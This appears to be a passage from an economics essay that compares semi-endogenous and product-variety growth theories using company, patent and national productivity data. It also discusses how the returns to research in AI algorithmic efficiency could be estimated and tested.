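The Chinese case is useful for thinking about AI because research effort grew unusually fast. When output is measured by employment, its growth rate rose, but research effort rose faster, by 24 percent a year. If λ were 0.5 because of duplicated work, research productivity would fall by 12 percent a year even with β at 0, which would account for most of the measured fall of 15.4 percent. An economist who sets λ to 1 would attribute the whole fall to ideas getting harder to find.

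### Companies that produce more patents per dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, reach a very different conclusion with data on every American private company with employees. They accept that research spending rose about threefold after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But they split the path from research to growth into two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth, and ask which one weakened.

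Between 1977 and 2017, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell among Compustat companies but rose among American companies as a whole. This is direct evidence that the choice of companies can reverse a trend. Compustat companies' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, and manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, the most influential ones, fell from 73 to 12 percent. Even among Compustat companies, citations from other companies and breakthrough patents both rose relative to research spending.

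Fort and colleagues also compare each company with itself over time. A company that doubled its research spending got about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the mid-2010s (the elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48). Government R&D surveys cover mostly large manufacturers, so the researchers repeated the comparison using payrolls at research laboratories and other professional offices, and using total payrolls. These estimates generally stayed flat or rose.

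They then found that companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this relationship didn't weaken. This growth slowed after 2002 for reasons common to many companies and unrelated to their own patents. One possible reason they suggest is that companies now gain less from one another's ideas.

These results contradict the claim that ideas, counted as patents, are getting harder to find, but β could still be above 0. If β is between 0 and 1, patents per dollar can rise while research productivity falls, because a patent count measures absolute gains and research productivity measures percentage growth.

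For example, a company with 100 patents needs 5 new ones in a year to increase its total by 5 percent. Once it has 1,000, it needs 50. Even if each research dollar produced twice as many patents as before, the company would have to spend five times as much to keep the total growing at that rate.

Fort and colleagues reasonably object that an exponent β chosen separately for each industry and period can fit any data. Their own evidence isn't causal, and they note that patents cover only some ideas. If unpatented ideas matter more for growth and have become harder to find, their measure would miss this.

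### Research that makes rivals' technology obsolete

Wider coverage explains only part of the disagreement. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) used census data to study American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. It found that the response of company TFP to research had risen sharply, as had the gain from an extra dollar of research.

Their explanation for slow national growth is that research has become better at raising a company's productivity, but the resulting ideas make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Suppose research adds 12 percent a year to the value of a company's technology and competition removes 10 percent, leaving growth of 2 percent. Later, the company does 1.5 times as much research, which adds 22 percent a year, but competition removes 20 percent, so growth is still 2 percent. Research productivity has fallen by a third if we measure net growth, but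 it has risen by 22 percent if we measure what the research added.

Bloom and colleagues measure net growth, which is what a company's owners see. Ando and colleagues try to measure what research contributes before rivals reduce its value. The right measure for estimating r depends on what A means. If a rival's better product makes an old one worthless, the old product's owner loses sales, but the best available technology has still improved.

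### Less suitable recruits

Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of American researchers halved. They agree with Bloom and colleagues that research productivity fell, but disagree about how much of the fall is permanent. Recruiting less able researchers reduces output per researcher, but only until the share of people in research stops growing.

A growing company can partly avoid a decline in the average ability of its researchers by hiring good ones from its competitors, but an industry that doubles in size has to find new people. The decline would not occur if a company added copies of the same AI system, since the thousandth copy is as able as the first. If r is estimated from growing human teams without correcting for ability, the estimate could therefore be too low for AI labour. The copies might still duplicate one another's work, perhaps more than people with different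 training would.

### What company data can say about AI

Specialist AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic are too young for the three-decade sample. Microsoft is old enough, but its sales and R&D spending cover many products besides AI. A study of the young labs could cover years instead of decades, but the selection problems would be worse, since there are only a few leading labs and economists study them because they succeeded.

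Suppose twenty labs triple their research effort each year, and luck makes their algorithmic efficiency grow between twofold and fourfold. An economist who later studies only the luckiest labs finds an r of ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26, instead of 1. If their luck then returns to average, r appears to drop to 1 just as the economist starts following them.

We also can't learn much about the typical lab from a small group of labs. In the two-decade Compustat sample, research productivity rose at 22 percent of companies. Four companies picked at random from that sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one with rising productivity.

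Revenue is an especially poor measure of progress in AI because it depends on how quickly people adopt the technology. Suppose a lab's efficiency and research effort both triple each year, while its revenue grows tenfold in one year and threefold in the next. The simple ratio based on revenue falls from 2.1 to 1.0, even though efficiency and research effort grew at the same rate in both years. A price war could also shrink revenue while the models improve, and a shortage of chips could limit revenue by preventing a lab from serving customers who want to pay.

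Data from individual labs could be much more useful if they measured technical progress directly. Labs could record how much compute they need to reach a fixed set of capabilities, along with the staff and experimental compute they used to get there. Monthly records would give more observations but couldn't show how research changes over decades. To avoid selecting labs for their success, economists could also choose a list of labs now and follow all of them, including any that later close, merge or give up research.

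The two-step method of Fort and colleagues would also work for AI. Labs could first record every idea they test, including those that fail, and how much each one improves efficiency. They could then measure how much those improvements add to revenue or to the work that AI systems do in research. If revenue growth slowed while experiments kept succeeding at the same rate, the cause would probably be the market. If each success brought a smaller percentage gain, or took more staff and compute to achieve, that would be much better evidence of diminishing returns than slower revenue growth.

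## Estimates from long time series

Company data can't show whether research spreads across a growing number of products, because many new product lines start in companies outside the sample. National statistics cover the whole economy and go back far enough to compare trends over half a century. Economists have used them to test semi-endogenous theory against the product-variety theory of Howitt and others, but disagree about which theory the data support.

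### One equation for two theories

Adding the number of products Q to the idea production function gives an equation that contains both theories:

g_A = α · (S/Q)^λ · A^(−β)

In semi-endogenous theory, β is above 0 and Q has no effect, so we can treat Q as constant. In product-variety (or Schumpeterian) theory, β is 0 and Q grows in proportion to the population, so effort per product can stay constant while the research workforce grows.

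Both theories can explain why a growing research workforce didn't make growth accelerate, but they make different predictions about future growth. In semi-endogenous theory, the rate of population growth eventually limits the rate of technological progress. In the product-variety theory, a country can sustain its growth by keeping the same share of its resources in research, and a larger share raises growth permanently.

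The ratio used to estimate r can't show which theory is right. Suppose research effort and the number of products both grow by 5 percent a year, and technology grows by 1.5 percent. The estimate of r is then 0.3, which implies a β of about 3.3 when λ is 1. But if the product-variety theory is right, β is 0 and the next improvement to each product is no harder than the last.

Jones objects that the product-variety theory depends on two coincidences, since β must be exactly 0 and Q must grow exactly as fast as the population. If β is slightly above 0, growth eventually dies out. If Q grows slightly more slowly than the research workforce, growth speeds up forever. Ha and Howitt (2006) reply in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* that these restrictions make their theory simpler, while semi-endogenous theory has more free parameters that can be adjusted to fit data that would otherwise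 count against it.

### Trends that stay together

Taking logarithms shows what each theory predicts:

ln g_A = ln α + λ · (ln S − ln Q) − β · ln A

If the growth rate of technology has no trend, the trends on the right-hand side must cancel. In semi-endogenous theory, the rise in S has to offset the rise in A. In the product-variety theory, A drops out, so S and Q have to rise together.

Economists call series cointegrated when each one trends or wanders but some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a stable level, so they never drift far apart. Wheat prices in two neighbouring towns are a typical example. Either price may end up far from where it began, but traders close any large gap between them.

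| Theory | β | Product variety | Series that should be cointegrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous | Above 0 | No effect | Technology and research effort |
| Product-variety | 0 | Grows as fast as the population | Research effort and product variety |
| Hybrid | Above 0 | Grows more slowly than the population | All three together |

Finding that S and Q stay together isn't enough to confirm the product-variety theory. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, points out that they also stay together in semi-endogenous theory if a constant share of people do research. The evidence favours the product-variety theory only if S and Q stay together and A and S drift apart.

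Testing for cointegration is necessary because unrelated trends can look closely related. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year while sales of electric cars grow by 50 percent a year. Plotting the logarithm of efficiency against the logarithm of car sales gives a straight line with a slope of 2.7, so a careless economist could conclude that car sales drive AI progress with an r of 2.7. The same mistake can happen with two unrelated series that each take a random step every year. Both will often drift in one direction for decades, and an ordinary regression will show a strong relationship. Herzer cites evidence that this tendency may be even stronger in data that combine many countries.

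A cointegration test checks whether the gap between the series closes again. If car sales slowed while efficiency kept tripling, the gap would grow and the apparent relationship would no longer hold.

### Fifty years of American data

Ha and Howitt (2007) used American data from about 1950 to 2000, when TFP growth averaged 1.4 percent a year with no significant trend. Over those years, growth in the number of research scientists and engineers fell by more than two-thirds, both in the United States and in the G5 countries together (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom). Semi-endogenous theory implies that TFP growth should eventually have fallen too. American research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP from 1957 to 2000, roughly as the product-variety theory requires.

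The formal tests supported the same conclusion. Ha and Howitt found no cointegration between productivity and any of their three measures of research effort. They then tried seven measures of effort per product, such as research spending divided by GDP and the number of researchers divided by employment. All seven passed a test for returning to a stable level, but five also had a statistically significant upward trend, which fits poorly with a theory in which effort per product must stay constant.

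They also fitted both theories to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then predicted productivity up to 2000 using the actual later figures for research. Semi-endogenous theory did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its average error was nearly twice the other theory's. It kept predicting a slowdown while TFP growth was rising. But when they fitted the theories to the whole period, neither described productivity much better than a steady trend that left out research.

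A regression of their productivity series on the number of G5 researchers gives an r of 0.26, close to other estimates for the American economy. But they tested the two series and found no cointegration, so the estimate could come from two unrelated trends.

Leaving out space and defence research, which was more than half of the total in some years, weakens Ha and Howitt's case for the product-variety theory. Growth in the number of civilian researchers has no significant downward trend, and civilian research spending rises as a share of GDP. Both findings fit semi-endogenous theory better. The forecasts still favour the product-variety theory, but the cointegration evidence becomes mixed, because the number of civilian researchers per worker no longer passes the test for returning to a stable level. Ha and Howitt argue against leaving this research out because the modern computer and aeronautics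 industries grew partly out of military projects.

They acknowledge that none of their tests is decisive. Failing to find cointegration doesn't prove there is none, and fifty years may be too short if the economy adjusts slowly.

### Why later studies disagree

Madsen (2008), in a paper also called *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, used international data. The method Herzer credits to him puts both theories into one regression:

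g_A = constant + ρ₁ · ln(S/Q) + ρ₂ · g_S

The product-variety theory predicts that ρ₁ is positive, because the level of effort per product determines growth. Semi-endogenous theory predicts that ρ₂ is positive, because growth depends on how fast effort is rising. In *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, Saunoris (2011) re-examined the two theories with American data from 1960 to 2007 and found support for the product-variety theory.

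Herzer shows that a positive ρ₁ doesn't rule out semi-endogenous theory. If a country temporarily puts more of its people into research, its technology grows faster for a while in either theory. The theories differ over whether the faster growth lasts, and this kind of regression can easily fail to detect that difference.

Herzer reviewed 17 studies and found much support for the product-variety theory, but also at least one serious weakness in each study. Some, for example, used patents to measure technology. The American stock of patents grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2014. In his model, output per worker should then have grown by about 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent. His own tests for 1980 to 2014 favoured semi-endogenous theory for the United States and for 19 other developed countries.

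Kruse-Andersen's *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (2023) also found evidence against the fully endogenous theory, using American data from 1953 to 2018. The 2017 working-paper version tests for cointegration between productivity, research intensity and employment. Separating intensity from employment is useful because a country can raise the share of its people in research only up to a point, while employment can grow as long as the population does.

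The choice of Q explains part of the disagreement. In Ha and Howitt's data, research spending as a share of GDP had no significant trend, but the number of G5 researchers per American worker rose by about 2 percent of its average level each year. Measuring product variety by GDP therefore gives roughly constant research effort per product, while measuring it by employment gives rising effort. Herzer used employment. He also warns that tests for a stable level can give false positives if they allow for too few past years of data.

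Counting only American researchers understates the growth in research effort if American companies learn from abroad, because the American share of G5 researchers fell from 64 percent in 1965 to 50 percent in 2000. But Ha and Howitt had no figures for the other four countries before 1965, so they used estimates that assume the ratio of foreign to American researchers was the same in 1950 as in 1965. Herzer avoided filled-in data, but the series therefore starts only in 1980. In a smaller country, most new technology probably comes from abroad, so the number of researchers there may explain little of its productivity growth.

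The period each study covers may matter most. Ha and Howitt's data end in 2000, after 25 years of rising TFP growth, and Saunoris's end in 2007. Semi-endogenous theory had wrongly predicted a slowdown in the 1980s and 1990s, but one began soon after 2000. The two studies that favour the theory run to 2014 and 2018, so they include more of the slowdown. This shifts the evidence towards semi-endogenous theory, but a single slowdown could have many other causes. In a working paper, Kruse-Andersen expected the slowdown to continue, with growth in GDP per worker eventually settling between zero and 1.1 percent a year.

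### Four ways to estimate the equation

Erdil and colleagues assume semi-endogenous theory and ask how well different methods can estimate its parameters. The simplest method, dividing the two growth rates, needs very little data but assumes balanced growth.

A second method is linear regression. Taking logarithms of the idea production function makes ln g_A a linear function of ln S and ln A, so a regression can estimate λ and β separately. This method fails if the level of technology ever falls, as American TFP did between 1976 and 1983, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm.

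The third method, maximum likelihood, adds random shocks to the equation and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed data most probable. It can handle years of decline and sudden jumps. But the results depend on how one models the shocks. Assuming that each research project has its own shock can give very different estimates from assuming that all research done at the same time shares one.

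The fourth method is Bayesian and was used for image recognition and other software with very little data. In those cases, much of the answer may come from the starting assumptions. Without such assumptions, estimating the equation requires at least four measurements of A, and more if the equation includes random shocks.

Erdil and colleagues also check Bloom and colleagues' method of calculating β from the fall in research productivity. The method works well in the original cases, with an error of only a few percent for American TFP. Erdil and colleagues still don't recommend it, because the error can grow when researchers average over long periods.

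### What the American productivity data can show

Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to Bloom and colleagues' data for American TFP from 1948 to 2014. They estimated λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, which gives an r of 0.245. Dividing the average growth rates gives a similar r of about 0.27 (1.41/5.15). The standard errors were 0.82 for λ and 2.51 for β, so both estimates are imprecise.

There are 67 years of data, but TFP and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974 between their logarithms. Whenever effort was higher, technology was also more advanced, so the data hardly show what would happen if only one of them changed. The effective number of observations for separating λ from β is roughly:

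67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

This matters for r mainly because we can't be sure that research drives TFP. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the possibility that λ is 0, which would mean that research effort has no effect (p = 0.13). λ was negative in 6 of 100 repeated fits, which show how much the estimates could vary by chance. Counting only the fits with a positive λ, r was about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056.

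They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research influences TFP at all. That is a good reason not to treat 0.3 as a measured fact, but it isn't evidence that research is useless. A test with so little independent information would often miss a real effect, and other sources provide better evidence of one, such as the crops that improved faster after new patent protection. The American series can provide an estimate of r only for someone who already believes that research drives TFP.

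### The growth-rate ratio outside balanced growth

Most estimates for AI have too little data for maximum likelihood, so they often rely on the ratio. Its error follows from the equation for how the growth rate changes. If h is the yearly change in ln g_A, then:

h = λ · g_S − β · g_A

Solving for β and dividing λ by the result gives:

r = (g_A / g_S) / [1 − h / (λ · g_S)]

The simple ratio equals the correct r when h is zero. It is too low when technological growth is speeding up and too high when growth is slowing down. The error is larger when λ is small or effort grows slowly.

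Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, so both triple each year. The ratio is then 1. But if the growth rate of efficiency is itself rising by 10 percent a year, h is about 0.1. With λ at 1, r is then 1.1/(1.1 − 0.1), or 1.1. With λ at 0.5, r is 0.55/(0.55 − 0.1), or about 1.2. The table gives results for other values.

| Yearly change in g_A | r if λ is 1 | r if λ is 0.5 | r if λ is 0.25 |
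|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Falls by 10% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rises by 10% | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| Rises by 20% | 1.22 | 1.57 | 3.67 |

For the chess program Stockfish, the correction divides the simple ratio by nearly 3, which accounts for the gap between its two estimates of r.

The same equation shows how long such an imbalance lasts. Rewriting it for 1/g_A, which is proportional to the technology's doubling time, gives:

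yearly change in 1/g_A = β − λ · g_S · (1/g_A)

If effort grows at a steady rate, the gap between the actual doubling time and its balanced value halves every 0.69/(λ · g_S) years. Each halving takes about 8 years for Stockfish and, with λ at 1 and effort growing by 4.7 percent a year, about 15 years for the American economy. Ha and Howitt's data cover half a century, or only about three halvings, so their tests could easily have missed a real link between research and productivity. They reply that if adjustment is this slow, semi-endogenous theory's long-run predictions have little relevance to policy and nobody can test them with the available data.

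AI would adjust much faster. If effort triples each year, the gap halves in about 8 months when λ is 1 and about 15 months when λ is 0.5. An imbalance from the early days of deep learning should therefore have largely disappeared. If efficiency growth keeps rising for many years, the likely reasons are that effort is also growing faster, the exponents are changing or the measurements have changed.

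### What a decade of AI data could test

The growth-rate ratio can be used with ten years of data if the efficiency measure stays the same throughout. The first and last values alone give an average growth rate but not h. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, so even the average is uncertain.

Suppose we had ten yearly estimates of g_A, each with an independent error of about 50 percent, which is reasonable given that published estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold growth a year. We could then estimate h only to within about 11 percentage points in either direction. If the simple ratio is 1 and h appears to be zero, r could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.11 with λ at 1, or from 0.83 to 1.25 with λ at 0.5. Both ranges include values above and below 1, even before accounting for other sources of error. If the yearly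 errors were only 20 percent, ten years of estimates would be enough to detect a 10 percent yearly rise in g_A, but five years would not.

Separating λ from β would be harder. Collecting data every quarter would give 40 observations in a decade, but if efficiency and effort were as closely correlated as in the American data, those 40 would be only about as informative as two. The Stockfish data were more informative because the number of tests rose and fell while the program kept improving.

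Cointegration tests would have an advantage on AI over national economies because a fast-growing field could go through many adjustments in ten years. But the tests also require a stable relationship, and AI developers have shifted within that time from training larger models to having models reason for longer. A test of the product-variety theory would also require a measure of Q. Counting AI products could mislead, because one improvement in training can help a company's chatbot, coding assistant and image generator at once.

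Forecasting is a more practical test. An economist could fit the idea production function to the first seven years of data and see whether it predicts the last three better than a constant growth rate does. If effort tripled every year, the two forecasts would be almost the same, so the test could not distinguish between them. But if a chip shortage halved the growth rate of effort, the forecasts would differ. With λ and β both equal to 1, the idea production function would predict that efficiency growth slows within a year from threefold to about 2.2-fold annually, while the constant-growth forecast would stay at threefold.
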